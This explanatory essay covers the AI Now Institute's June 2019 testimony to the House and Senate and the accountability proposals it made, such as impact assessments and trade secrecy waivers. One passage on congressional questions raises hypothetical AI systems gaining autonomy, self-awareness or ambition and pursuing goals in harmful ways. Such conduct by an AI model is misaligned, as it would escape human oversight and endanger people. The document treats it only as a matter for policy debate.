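# AI Now's Congressional Testimony and Federal Policy Work, 2018 to 2019

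## The AI Now Institute and the proposals it brought to Washington

The AI Now Institute is a research organisation that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It was part of New York University (NYU) until 2022. In June 2019 two of its staff members testified to the United States Congress on consecutive days. Rashida Richardson, the director of policy research, spoke to a Senate subcommittee on 25 June about persuasive technology, meaning design that keeps people using internet platforms. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder, spoke to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 26 June about the ethics of AI. Both drew on AI Now's earlier publications. For instance, Richardson (2019) reused whole phrases from the institute's December 2018 annual report when she asked Congress, in *Optimizing for Engagement*, to make companies give up certain claims to secrecy.

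### Founders, money and staff

Whittaker and Kate Crawford started AI Now in 2016. Whittaker led a research group at Google, and Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft who studied large data systems and their social consequences. Also in 2016, Crawford co-chaired an Obama White House symposium on the social and economic implications of AI, according to *Kate Crawford*, a profile by the Berlin arts centre HKW. In *Artificial Intelligence*, her written statement to the House, Whittaker (2019) dates AI Now's founding to 2016, the year of the first symposium and the first annual report, but the AI Now Institute now gives 2017, the year of its official launch at NYU.

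*New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, the NYU Tandon engineering school's account of the launch on 15 November 2017, sets out the institute's purpose. The founders wanted to know what happens to people and their civil rights when AI enters fields such as health care and law, and they thought computer scientists could not find out alone. Six NYU schools backed the institute, including law, business and education, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined as a partner to help identify the communities most affected. Research covered four areas: bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, labour and automation, and safety and critical infrastructure. Crawford told the launch audience that the introduction of new tools is "deeply connected to power", and the institute's later proposals mostly follow from that idea. They are more about who may inspect software, refuse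 it or contest its results than about making it more accurate.

Foundations supplied much of the money. The MacArthur Foundation's *New York University*, a list of its grants to the university, shows $25,000 for the 2016 symposium, $10,000 for the next one, and $1.5 million in general support, awarded in 2017 for a little over four years. Smaller grants in 2018 and 2019 paid for workshops on suing over government algorithms. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program* records another $250,000, approved in August 2019, two months after the hearings.

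Some money came from the industry too. *AI Now Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups, lists Microsoft Research and the AI laboratory DeepMind among past funders. It cites AI Now's website but gives no sums or years. The institute now takes no corporate donations, but in 2018 both founders also held posts at companies whose conduct they were criticising. That is a fair reason to read their work with some care, although their recommendations were hardly favourable to either employer.

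Richardson ran AI Now's policy work from April 2018 to October 2020, according to her curriculum vitae (Richardson, 2023). She was a lawyer who had come from the New York Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU's state affiliate, where she led work on privacy, surveillance and education. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rashida Richardson* adds that she had once worked at Facebook. At AI Now she researched how governments and companies used data-driven systems and drafted legal rules to address the problems she found. Jason Schultz, of NYU's law school, worked with her on much of this.

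### The ten recommendations of December 2018

AI Now's annual reports survey the year in AI and open with a list of recommendations. The third report, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), contains ten. It came out after a bad year for the industry, in which leaked documents showed IBM's Watson system recommending unsafe cancer treatments and Google staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon.

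| | Recommendation | Addressee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the agencies that already oversee each sector more power to audit and monitor AI there | Government |
| 2 | Regulate facial recognition and affect recognition stringently, through national laws | Government |
| 3 | Build internal accountability beyond ethics guidelines, including seats for employees on the board | Companies |
| 4 | Waive trade secrecy and other legal claims that block accountability in the public sector | Companies, and the public bodies that buy from them |
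| 5 | Protect conscientious objectors, employee organising and ethical whistleblowers | Companies |
| 6 | Apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products and services | Government (consumer protection agencies) |
| 7 | Look beyond recruitment and end exclusion and discrimination in the workplace | Companies |
| 8 | Account for the "full stack supply chain" of AI systems | None named |
| 9 | Fund litigation, labour organising and community participation | None named |
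| 10 | Widen university AI programmes beyond computer science and engineering | Universities |

Only three of the ten proposals are addressed directly to government. Congress could still turn several of the others into law by requiring companies to do what AI Now was asking them to do voluntarily.

In AI Now's first recommendation, Whittaker and colleagues opposed relying on a single national AI safety body or a general certification scheme, a position on which people who favour regulation disagree. They argued that health, education, criminal justice and welfare each have their own history, rules and hazards, and that a general regulator would struggle to know enough about all of them. Their models were the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The argument works best where such an agency exists. Criminal justice, one of their examples, has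 no federal body that licenses the software police departments and courts buy, so "expanding the powers" of the sector's regulator would mean creating one.

AI Now wanted strong oversight of facial recognition, software that identifies a person or confirms an identity from an image of the face. It also wanted clear limits on the technology and a right for communities to refuse it, and it considered public notice alone insufficient. It was more critical of affect recognition, software that claims to read emotion or character from the face, voice or body. In its view, such software lacked robust scientific support and recalled phrenology. AI Now did not call for a general halt to either technology until its 2019 annual report.

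The fourth and sixth recommendations needed the fewest new legal powers. A trade secrecy waiver is a company's agreement not to use trade secret claims to block auditors, courts or regulators, and any city can require one in its contracts. Truth-in-advertising law forbids deceptive claims about products, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already enforces it.

The eighth proposal, the most ambitious, calls for an accounting of the "full stack supply chain", which AI Now defines as everything an AI system depends on: data, models, interfaces, hardware, energy and labour, including the little-seen work of people who label data and moderate content. Crawford had tried this for one product earlier in 2018, mapping the labour, data and natural resources behind an Amazon Echo speaker. Whittaker and colleagues said that responsible auditing requires such an accounting, but did not say who should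 carry it out for the thousands of other products on sale, or who should pay.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

AI Now's proposal for public agencies was much more detailed. AI Now Institute (2017) had called for an end to "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine, in core public institutions such as criminal justice. Six months later, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) described what an agency should do instead. Crawford and Whittaker were co-authors, and Richardson helped with the drafting. An algorithmic impact assessment is a review of an automated system's likely effects, with public input. An agency carries it out before buying or using the system and repeats it afterwards. The idea came largely from the environmental impact statement, which federal agencies must prepare before they take actions that significantly affect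 the environment.

An agency first has to publish its own definition of an "automated decision system", even if it believes it has no such systems, so that the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable. The definition should be narrow enough that the agency doesn't have to assess spell-checkers, but broad enough to include the software that assigns children to schools. It should cover the code, the training data, and the officials who enter information and act on the results.

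The agency next discloses the purpose, reach, internal rules for use and timetable of each existing or proposed system. This duty applies however the agency acquired the system, because some of the most contentious systems never go through ordinary procurement. For example, the data company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

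The agency then assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities. It says how it will address any problems it finds and explains why those communities should expect a net benefit. It publishes the assessment in enough detail for outside experts to check, with a plain summary for everyone else. The last disclosure is a plan for giving outside researchers and auditors access to the system soon after it goes into use. Reisman and colleagues suggest within six months. In many cases, they need inputs, outputs and past decisions more than source code. The agency keeps a public log of who has access, affected communities may propose researchers they trust, and the researchers publish their findings.

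The agency must publish all four disclosures before finalizing its decision. The public can comment on them separately or together. If the agency has hidden a system, overlooked a serious concern or let a vendor withhold information through sweeping trade secret claims, and still refuses to correct the problem after the comment period, people can appeal to an oversight body or a court. A successful challenge can stop the system from being used. The agency repeats the whole assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years, with a lighter update where nothing important has changed.

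Suppose a city wants to buy a tool that scores defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending, to help judges decide on bail. Its criminal justice agency publishes a definition that covers statistical models of an individual defendant's risk. It announces the proposed purchase, the hearings at which judges will see the scores, and the starting date. In its self-assessment, it notes that the tool was trained on arrest records, which reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes, and it compares error rates for Black and white defendants. The vendor agrees in the contract to waive secrecy over its validation tests, and the agency promises to give a university team the scores and case outcomes within six months.

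During the comment period, the public defenders object that nobody has studied how judges will interpret a score of seven. If the agency ignores them, they can ask the oversight body or a court to block the tool. If the agency answers them, it may buy the tool and two years later want judges to use the scores in sentencing as well. A light update will not be enough then, because the context has changed.

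An agency can make software harmful by changing it after purchase. Whittaker and colleagues recount that the immigration enforcement agency ICE altered its risk assessment software until it recommended detention for every person in custody. A single review before purchase would not have caught those changes.

The framework has limits, some of which Reisman and colleagues conceded. It sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness, so an agency could complete every step and still adopt a poor tool. Much would depend on how willing the oversight body or the court was to intervene. An assessment can also miss harms. Reisman and colleagues cited a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Outside review also costs money, and they feared "an unfunded tax on researchers"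 and on the communities those researchers work with. They suggested a government-wide office, like an inspector general's, or a fund to pay auditors.

They also worried that agencies would tick the boxes and give the matter no further thought. Canada's government now requires its agencies that use algorithms to complete impact assessments, which *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) describes as "checklist-style".

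The 2018 framework applied only to public agencies. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2019, would have placed a similar duty on private companies.

### Congress and the federal government in early 2019

The United States had no general federal statute on AI when Richardson and Whittaker went to Washington. The main statement of national policy was an executive order, Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on 11 February 2019. It directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more government data and computing power to researchers, and train workers. The order named civil liberties and privacy among its principles. It also directed the White House budget office to prepare guidance for agencies on regulating AI, including how to reduce barriers to its use. It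 placed no duties on companies. AI Now wanted public oversight of systems before they went into use, and little in the order supported this.

Older laws still applied but had gaps. Richardson observed that discrimination law tends to focus on individual acts and is poorly suited to bias that a system produces across a whole population. The FTC could pursue deceptive advertising, but she wrote that it had not yet examined or tested many AI products. Cities and states were moving faster. New York City passed a law on automated decision systems in 2018, and San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019.

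A congressional hearing gives an outside group a modest way to take part in this process. A committee invites the witnesses, most of them chosen by the majority party, and each files written testimony beforehand, which can be long. Whittaker's has dozens of footnotes. At the hearing, the witness has about five minutes to summarise the testimony, and then members take turns asking questions, usually for five minutes each. Afterwards they may send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing and the committee prints with the transcript. A witness's recommendations are not binding, and a member who likes a proposal still has to put it in a bill and win enough votes to pass it.

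## Whittaker's testimony to the House Science Committee, 26 June 2019

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology oversees federal research bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Other committees handle consumer protection and employment law. The Science Committee's hearing on the societal and ethical implications of AI lasted about two hours, and Whittaker spoke first of the four witnesses. The others were Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no mass-market product; Joy Buolamwini, a graduate researcher at MIT who had founded the Algorithmic Justice League and tested commercial facial analysis software for bias; and Georgia Tourassi, who ran a health data institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where her team used AI to extract information from cancer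 records.

The chair, Texas Democrat Eddie Bernice Johnson, complained that the Trump administration's executive order and research plan treated ethics as "an add-on". Jim Baird of Indiana, who gave the Republicans' opening statement, was glad the administration had made AI research a priority. He said the committee would spend the next few months on bipartisan legislation to support a national AI strategy.

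### Whittaker's position at Google

Whittaker still worked for Google when she testified. Johnson introduced her as a research scientist at NYU and co-director of AI Now with more than a decade in the industry. Neither Johnson's introduction nor Whittaker's opening statement identified Google as her employer. Whittaker (2019) came closer to saying so in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, where she wrote that she had "proudly organized with fellow tech workers at Google and beyond".

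Whittaker was in open conflict with Google by the time she testified. She had helped to organise the November 2018 walkout, in which some 20,000 Google employees protested against its handling of sexual harassment. In April 2019 she and a colleague, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them, in an internal letter that Fortune (2019) obtained. According to a news excerpt on the AI Now Institute's website, Whittaker wrote that she could stay at Google only if she would "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her role at AI Now. Daily Maverick (2019) reported her departure on 16 July, less than three weeks after the hearing. The walkout organisers published her farewell note on their Medium account, GoogleWalkout, in *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*. The note refers readers to her testimony for a longer discussion of who bears the risks of AI.

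Committee members would have benefited from knowing that Whittaker had a grievance against one of the companies she was criticising, but that she also knew it as an employee and was risking her job.

### The written argument

Whittaker begins with systems that work worse for some people than for others, such as voice recognition that recognizes masculine voices better and medical software that fails on dark skin. She then argues that better accuracy would not be enough, because governments and employers can use an accurate system to monitor and control people who have little power to object. Her first example, an ACLU test in which Amazon's facial recognition software falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, supports this argument poorly because it shows a problem of accuracy. The immigration case later in the statement supports it better.

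Her example from education is Gaggle, which sells school districts software that scans students' social media and their messages on school networks for signs of danger or mental illness. Much of what it flagged was minor, such as swearing, and in one district it flagged more than a dozen students for using the word "gay". Whittaker objects that schools adopted the software without good evidence that it made anyone safer, and that nobody could say how a student might contest how the software classified a private message.

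Whittaker says that many of AI's core techniques are decades old, and that the recent boom came from huge amounts of data and computing power that only a handful of companies possess. Most start-ups rent their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The same few companies therefore shape most of the technology, and their marketing departments write much of what the public knows about it. Trade secret claims, confidential contracts and laws that companies can use to threaten researchers make it hard for outsiders to check the marketing. Even the existence of a contract may be secret. Tenants in Brooklyn learned of their landlord's plan for facial recognition only because their building was rent-stabilised and he had to apply to a state agency.

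Whittaker welcomes companies' ethics principles but doubts that they restrain anyone. In June 2018 Google promised not to build technology that violated human rights principles. Two months later, journalists revealed that it was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google appears to have dropped the project after staff and human rights groups objected, but it never explained how the project fit its principles. Whittaker concludes that organised workers were among the main checks on the industry, and that the country needed stronger checks.

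### The evidence

Arkansas used an algorithm to calculate how many hours of home care chronically ill Medicaid patients would receive. Because of an error, it gave many of them far too few. Whittaker describes patients who sat in their own waste, could not reach food, or could not turn over to prevent bedsores. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and eventually audited the system, and she suggests that the harm might otherwise have continued. She does not say what the error was or how many people it affected. Still, the case supports her proposals on disclosure and secrecy quite well, since patients needed a lawsuit to get the system examined.

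Her evidence on policing came from AI Now. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) studied predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. They called police records "dirty" if corrupt, biased or unlawful practices had shaped them, as when officers plant evidence or face pressure to make the crime figures look good. The danger is a loop in which the software sends officers back to the places where they already made most of their arrests, and the new arrests seem to confirm the forecast.

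Richardson and colleagues found thirteen jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under government investigation or court-supervised reform for misconduct. They compared the official findings with public information about the software. In nine jurisdictions, records from the period of misconduct were "available to train or otherwise inform" the system, and in the other four the evidence was inconclusive. They found strong evidence that a system in Chicago had used such records. They thought this extremely likely in New Orleans but could not confirm it. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information was public for them to assess the risk properly.

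Whittaker presented this as more certain than it was. Her written statement says that police in at least nine jurisdictions were using or developing tools "on" data from periods of misconduct. When Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon asked how to protect marginalised communities, Whittaker replied that corrupt and racist policing was creating the data that trained these systems. According to the study, secrecy makes it hard to establish a direct link between the bad records and the software. The finding of nine out of thirteen jurisdictions also can't show how common the problem is nationally, because the researchers chose places with documented misconduct.

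PredPol, a vendor whose software forecast where crimes would occur, said that it used only the type, place and time of each reported crime and left out drug offences and traffic citations, where officers have the most discretion. Richardson and colleagues replied that officers also use discretion when they decide what to record as a crime. For instance, Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, although nobody has shown that PredPol used those records. The researcher P. Jeffrey Brantingham argued for finding and correcting biases in police data instead of rejecting the data outright. The AI Now study gives good reasons to doubt that these biases can be found and corrected, but it compared documents and did not test any software's forecasts.

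The immigration case concerns ICE's risk assessment software, which the Department of Homeland Security adopted in 2012. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022) explains that the department meant the software to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or endanger others. The Intercept (2020) reported that the software originally had four possible outputs: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, and referral to a supervisor. Whittaker told the committee that ICE removed the release option in 2017. ICE detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history that year, over three times as many as the year before.

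The change itself is strong evidence for her argument, since more accurate scores would not have helped anyone once release was no longer an option. The detention figures are weaker evidence of what the software did, because the Trump administration was also changing whom ICE arrested. People who sued over the New York field office argued that more of those arrested after 2017 qualified for release. A rise in detentions therefore reflects changes in both who was arrested and how custody was decided.

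Whittaker also seems to have misdescribed the study she cited. She said it had found that ICE repeatedly modified the tool to reduce its officers' punitive behaviour. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) measured that behaviour between 2012 and 2016 by comparing how often officers objected in writing to low-risk and to high-risk scores. The published version (Koulish and Calvo, 2021) describes how the officers' objections informed more punitive scoring rules. This is nearly the opposite of what she told Congress, but it supports her argument about power better.

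In discussing the workforce, Whittaker drew on *Discriminating Systems*, a report she had published that April with Sarah Myers West and Crawford after a year's research. Women made up 10% of AI research staff at Google and 15% at Facebook. Black workers made up only 2.5% of all employees at Google and 4% each at Facebook and Microsoft. More than 80% of AI professors were men. Whittaker took most of these numbers from the companies' reports and from journalism, and noted that there were no figures for transgender workers.

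The numbers show who builds AI, but it is harder to show that a narrow workforce causes biased products. Whittaker mainly pointed to a pattern in which systems fail people who are already marginalised, and said she had yet to encounter one biased against white men as such. Buolamwini offered a mechanism, which is that developers miss errors affecting particular groups if they never think to test those groups separately. She got the idea of testing software on combinations of skin type and gender from reading the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed that courts could miss discrimination against people who were both Black and female. Testing Amazon's product this way revealed no errors for white men and a 31% error rate for women of colour.

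### The four recommendations

Whittaker gave Congress four proposals, each of which went further than what AI Now had asked for in 2018.

| Proposal to Congress in June 2019 | AI Now's position in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Require algorithmic impact assessments in the public and private sectors before anyone acquires or uses an AI system | Public agencies should carry them out |
| Require technology companies to waive trade secrecy and other legal claims that hinder oversight | Companies should waive these claims in the public sector |
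| Require public disclosure, by name and vendor, of systems involved in any decision about consumers | Public agencies should disclose their own systems |
| Strengthen legal protection for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors in technology companies | Companies should protect them |

The extension to private companies was the largest change, and Whittaker said little about how it would work. A city agency can hold a public comment period before it buys software, but a company that updates its product every week would need a different process. It is also unclear which users or bystanders the company would have to consult. Whittaker told the committee that Canada had adopted the assessment framework, but the Canadian version was the sort of checklist that AI Now had warned against.

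The third proposal dealt with the ready-made AI that large companies rent out to other businesses, which use it under their own names. A person rejected for a job because of a faulty system may not know that software was involved, let alone that Amazon or Google made it. Without that information, she could hardly challenge the decision.

Whittaker left regulation of facial recognition off the list, although it had been the second recommendation of the 2018 annual report. She also omitted truth-in-advertising law, but brought it up when Haley Stevens of Michigan asked why the country was overconfident about AI and underprepared for it. Whittaker blamed marketing and said companies should face penalties for claims they could not back up.

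### Questions on secrecy, liability and work

Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked how companies could give up their trade secrets without losing ground to China and other competitors. Whittaker answered that she did not want them to open everything to everyone. The trade secrecy waiver would apply to independent auditors, researchers studying bias and inaccuracy, and people examining where companies had licensed and applied their systems. This is reasonable, since an auditor can examine a system under a duty of confidentiality without handing it to a competitor. But Whittaker did not mention such a duty or say who would qualify as an auditor, and McNerney moved on to other witnesses.

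Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked how to make developers build in safety when users might not notice the benefit. Clark suggested competitions, such as one to build the least biased system. Whittaker said companies should be liable for the harm their systems cause, and the most powerful people inside them should bear the most responsibility. Liability was not among her four proposals, but it would have reinforced them, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to do a serious impact assessment. An injured person who wants to sue also needs to know which system was involved.

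She told Conor Lamb of Pennsylvania that American workers had almost no privacy protection. Amazon's warehouse software, she said, tracked each worker's speed through a wrist sensor, issued warnings and could dismiss people automatically. Other companies sold employers software that they claimed could predict from a worker's typing whether she would quit, with no scientific evidence that it could. Lamb also worried that unions might have to bargain over an AI system without access to the data needed to understand it.

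Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, then asked what Congress might do. Whittaker suggested impact assessments, which she summarized in three steps: examine the data, design and incentives behind a system; examine the workplace where the employer will use it; and consult the people it will affect. She argued that workers often know more than engineers about how a system works in practice. She did not say what would happen if the workers objected and the employer went ahead anyway.

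She made two mistakes in these answers, neither of which affects her argument. She said a protest by Amazon warehouse workers took place in Michigan, but it was in Minneapolis, as she wrote in her statement. She also mentioned a "Virginia teachers strike" in which a school district had insisted on health trackers. The strike was in West Virginia in 2018, and the tracking scheme was part of the state's health plan for public employees.

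### Federal testing or a tax on revenue

Clark thought the government should first learn to measure AI. He proposed that an agency such as NIST develop tests for problems like bias and run them regularly with universities, so that the public would know what systems did badly and "who they're failing". He told McNerney that such testing was necessary but not sufficient. It would require little new law and be useful whatever Congress decided later, but the results would not oblige anyone to fix or withdraw a product.

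Buolamwini was more concerned about who pays for the research. An Amazon vice president had publicly attacked the Amazon study, and she wanted funding that did not depend on the companies under study. She suggested adding a tax to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 0.5% on the revenue of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple. The tax would raise more than $4 billion a year for research in the public interest and for people harmed by AI.

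The two plans would work better together, and both would benefit from Whittaker's waiver, because neither a good NIST test nor ample funding for independent researchers guarantees access to the software. Buolamwini could audit Amazon's facial analysis because anyone could buy it, but a company can keep outsiders away from software that it uses only on its own job applicants.

### Sentience and superhuman intelligence

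Two Democrats thought the panel was missing a larger danger. Don Beyer of Virginia asked what happens when AI runs the rest of our lives, which he called "the Skynet question" after the hostile machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films. Clark replied that systems would become more capable and receive more autonomy, so the government should build institutions now to measure them, much as it forecasts the weather. Beyer asked Buolamwini whether AI might become conscious without anyone intending it. She thought this worry could distract from badly trained AI, and cited a recent study in which pedestrian-tracking software missed children more often than adults.

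Brad Sherman of California compared humanity to the Neanderthals and asked what share of AI research went into detecting and preventing self-awareness and ambition in machines. Nobody gave him a figure, but Clark said OpenAI's safety team worked on preventing systems from achieving goals in harmful ways and on teaching them human values. Sherman replied that he wanted a tool that did not seek to affect the world, not "a really nice new form of intelligence" to replace him. He also recalled experts telling the committee in 2003 that by 2028 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a human. Whittaker offered no date and questioned the test because it depends on a definition of what is human.

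Sherman made a stronger argument than Buolamwini. We can infer little about what later systems will be able to do from software that cannot detect a child today, and a government can worry about both current failures and future capabilities. Clark was the only witness who tried to connect the two concerns. Whittaker's proposals would also have helped somewhat here, because people inside a laboratory may be the first to notice a dangerous system and need legal protection if they report it.

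### The National AI Initiative Act

The record stayed open for two weeks after the hearing. Whittaker's answers to the committee's written questions are on pages 120 to 122 of the printed volume, reproduced as images that do not appear in the online transcript. In September the committee held another hearing, on AI and the workforce. Nextgov's *Experts Urge Congress to Consider Implications of AI Bias and Human-Robot Interactions* (2019) described it as part of the committee's work towards a national strategy.

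The legislation that Baird had announced became the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill, over President Trump's veto, on 1 January 2021. The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI, created an advisory committee and authorised money for research. It did not require impact assessments, trade secrecy waivers or disclosure to consumers, or give technology workers new protection. This was partly because the House Science Committee's remit let it direct research agencies far more easily than it could regulate employers or sellers.

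Clark came closest to getting what he had asked for. The act required NIST to develop a framework for assessing AI systems and managing their risks. NIST published the framework, which is voluntary for companies, in January 2023.

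## The Senate testimony and the campaign for algorithmic accountability

The 25 June hearing at which Richardson spoke was mainly about how internet platforms keep people watching. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee on communications, technology, innovation and the internet, was developing a bill to let people use a platform without algorithms tailoring it to their personal data. The New York Times had reported that month that YouTube was recommending home videos of children to people who watched sexual content, and several senators wanted Google to explain.

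Google sent Maggie Stanphill, who worked on its "digital well-being" programme. The other witnesses were Tristan Harris, whose Center for Humane Technology campaigns against addictive design, and Stephen Wolfram, founder of the software company Wolfram Research. Richardson took a wider view than they did. She also discussed software that helps decide who receives Medicaid or goes to jail before trial, and her proposals would have covered nearly every company that uses algorithms to make decisions about consumers.

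### Three risks

Richardson argued in her written testimony that AI companies posed three risks that existing law handled poorly. The first was biased data. Amazon had built an experimental tool to rank job applicants, and abandoned it in 2018 because the tool had learned from past hiring to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and any CV containing the word "women's". Richardson pointed out that one of the richest AI companies had failed to fix the problem, while start-ups were selling similar tools. Amazon's failure is a good reason to test the start-ups' products, though it doesn't show that they had the same fault.

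Her other example was Facebook, whose advertising system showed housing and job adverts to different groups in line with racial and gender stereotypes. In a written answer after the hearing, Richardson explained how an investigator could find out who was responsible. Advertisers choose an audience, and Facebook's software decides which of those people see the advert. The investigator would need the form on which advertisers make their choices, the choices themselves, and demographic data on both the chosen audience and the people who saw the advert. A skew that appears only at the second step comes from Facebook's delivery system. Outsiders can't make this comparison without Facebook's records, which is why secrecy mattered so much to AI Now.

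The second risk was that companies design software to pursue their own goals and ignore the harm to everyone else. Richardson's main example was Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. It sent drivers off crowded highways and through residential streets that were not built for the traffic, which she said caused more accidents. In 2017, drivers in California also complained that it had directed them towards wildfires. The residential streets illustrate her point well, because shortening drivers' journeys harmed people who had never installed Waze. They are weaker evidence of a conflict between the company and its customers, since both wanted shorter journeys. The wildfire directions helped nobody and look more like an ordinary design failure.

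The third risk was the "black box", which companies protect with trade secret claims. In her written testimony, Richardson said there was "often" no evidence that legitimate inspection would harm a company's competitive position. She left out "often" when she spoke, which made the claim much harder to defend.

### The seven recommendations

Richardson gave the Senate seven recommendations and Whittaker gave the House four. The table compares both lists with the ten recommendations of the 2018 annual report.

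| Proposal | Senate list | House list |
|---|---|---|
| **From the 2018 annual report** | | |
| 1. More power for each sector's regulator | No | No |
| 2. Strict regulation of facial and affect recognition | No | No |
| 3. Internal accountability at companies | No | No |
| 4. Trade secrecy waivers | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Protection for whistleblowers and objectors | Yes, whistleblowers only | Yes, both |
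| 6. Truth-in-advertising law | Yes | No, but Whittaker raised it in an answer |
| 7. An end to workplace discrimination | No | No |
| 8. Accounting for the full stack supply chain | Yes | No |
| 9. Money for litigation and organising | No | No |
| 10. Broader university programmes | No | No |
| **From elsewhere** | | |
| Algorithmic impact assessments | Yes, for companies | Yes, for companies and government |
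| Disclosure of systems by name and vendor | Yes | Yes |
| Revival of the Office of Technology Assessment | Yes | No |

Most of the missing items were tasks for companies, funders or universities. The omission of facial recognition is surprising, because AI Now had asked for national laws on it only six months earlier. Richardson mentioned limits that local governments had placed on risky technologies, and cited San Francisco's ban in a footnote, but did not ask Congress to do the same. Her omission is easier to explain than Whittaker's because her hearing was about internet platforms.

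Richardson wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions from 1972 to 1995, and give it a larger job. The new office would gather technical experts and people likely to be affected by a risky product, check the company's claims before release, and monitor the product afterwards. The old office wrote reports and had no control over products, and Richardson did not say whether the new one could block a release. Congress probably couldn't give it that power, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A revived office could still have warned the public and regulators.

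Richardson also proposed that companies do the accounting for the supply chain themselves and send the results to the agency that regulates AI in their sector. The 2018 report had left open who would do it. Her proposal on advertising was the most modest of the seven, because she only asked Congress to help the FTC use its existing powers.

### Questions from the senators

Wolfram told Thune that an algorithm simple enough to explain could not do anything very interesting. Thune then asked whether companies should have to explain their algorithms. Richardson called transparency "an interim step". She said that lawmakers and the public need it to work out who is at fault, but that companies will not take care until the law also makes them liable.

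The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wanted more human supervision of algorithms. Richardson agreed, but warned against blaming junior employees for systems they had no part in designing. She thought responsibility should fall on the people who set a system's goals and decide how to use it. Otherwise, a company could satisfy a rule about human supervision by hiring somebody to take the blame.

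Stanphill told Schatz that no Google product, including YouTube, used persuasive technology. When she tried to explain, Schatz said, "I don't know what any of that meant," and turned to Richardson for help. Richardson suggested that Google had a business reason to define the term narrowly. Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, asked whether company boards ever discussed the social effects of their products. Richardson doubted it, because product teams work separately from one another. Although Stanphill had just told Tester that she did not know whether YouTube used personal data in its recommendations, she replied that well-being was a company-wide goal.

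Richardson was less convincing on political bias. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, read a long list of accounts that Instagram had suggested to his conservative staff, none of which belonged to a prominent conservative. Richardson said research had found no partisan gap in engagement and that the accounts were probably trending. She named no study, and engagement with posts is different from which accounts Instagram recommends.

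Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, feared that transparency rules for complex AI could amount to a ban on innovation. In response, Richardson proposed the impact assessment. She said European companies already did a similar review for data protection, but hers would be public so that people could debate whether a tool was worth its risks. Young promised to be "attentive" to the proposal and asked if his office could work with her on it. It was the warmest response she got from a Republican, but Young did not sponsor the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was already before the full committee.

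### Replies from Google, Wolfram and Harris

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called Richardson's recommendations "extraordinarily promising and important" and asked the other three witnesses to comment on them in writing.

Google answered that publishing the full code behind its products would help spammers and fraudsters manipulate them and do little for honest users, who benefit more from a clear explanation than from code. Google added that explaining complex systems is often too expensive to do at scale, and that unreasonable requirements might block life-saving uses of AI.

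Richardson had not asked companies to publish their code. Confidential audits would keep it from spammers and from the competitors who worried McNerney. Google nearly conceded this when it wrote that an auditor or legal investigator needs a different explanation from a layperson. Google's worry is a stronger objection to published impact assessments, because a detailed account of a spam filter could help people evade it. A law could let companies omit such details from the public version. Google did not comment on the other proposals, including those on whistleblowers and advertising.

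Wolfram went through the list item by item but declined to discuss advertising, the Office of Technology Assessment or whistleblowers, which were outside his expertise. He thought the trade secrecy waiver was "overly broad" if it removed all protection from technology companies. Richardson's proposal didn't go that far, but its phrase "other legal claims" was vague enough to worry a company's lawyers.

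Wolfram was right to question the scope of Richardson's disclosure proposal. Richardson wanted companies to name the technologies "involved in any decision" about consumers, and Wolfram asked if this would include basic software and data sources. Taken literally, the phrase would cover even the database that stores a customer's address. A workable law would have to list the decisions that matter, such as those about jobs, credit and housing. Wolfram also asked how far down the supply chain a company would have to go, and whether it would have to account for hardware and networks. Richardson's written testimony set no limit.

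Wolfram's objection to impact assessments came from his scientific work. Some computations are "irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. He concluded that people's ability to foresee the consequences of software is fundamentally limited. This is true, but an assessment doesn't have to predict every result. A company can run a hiring tool on ten thousand old applications and compare how it scores men and women, even if nobody can explain a single score. Buolamwini had audited Amazon's facial analysis software similarly. Wolfram's argument is stronger against predictions of how a product will change society, and it is a good reason to repeat assessments after release, as AI Now proposed.

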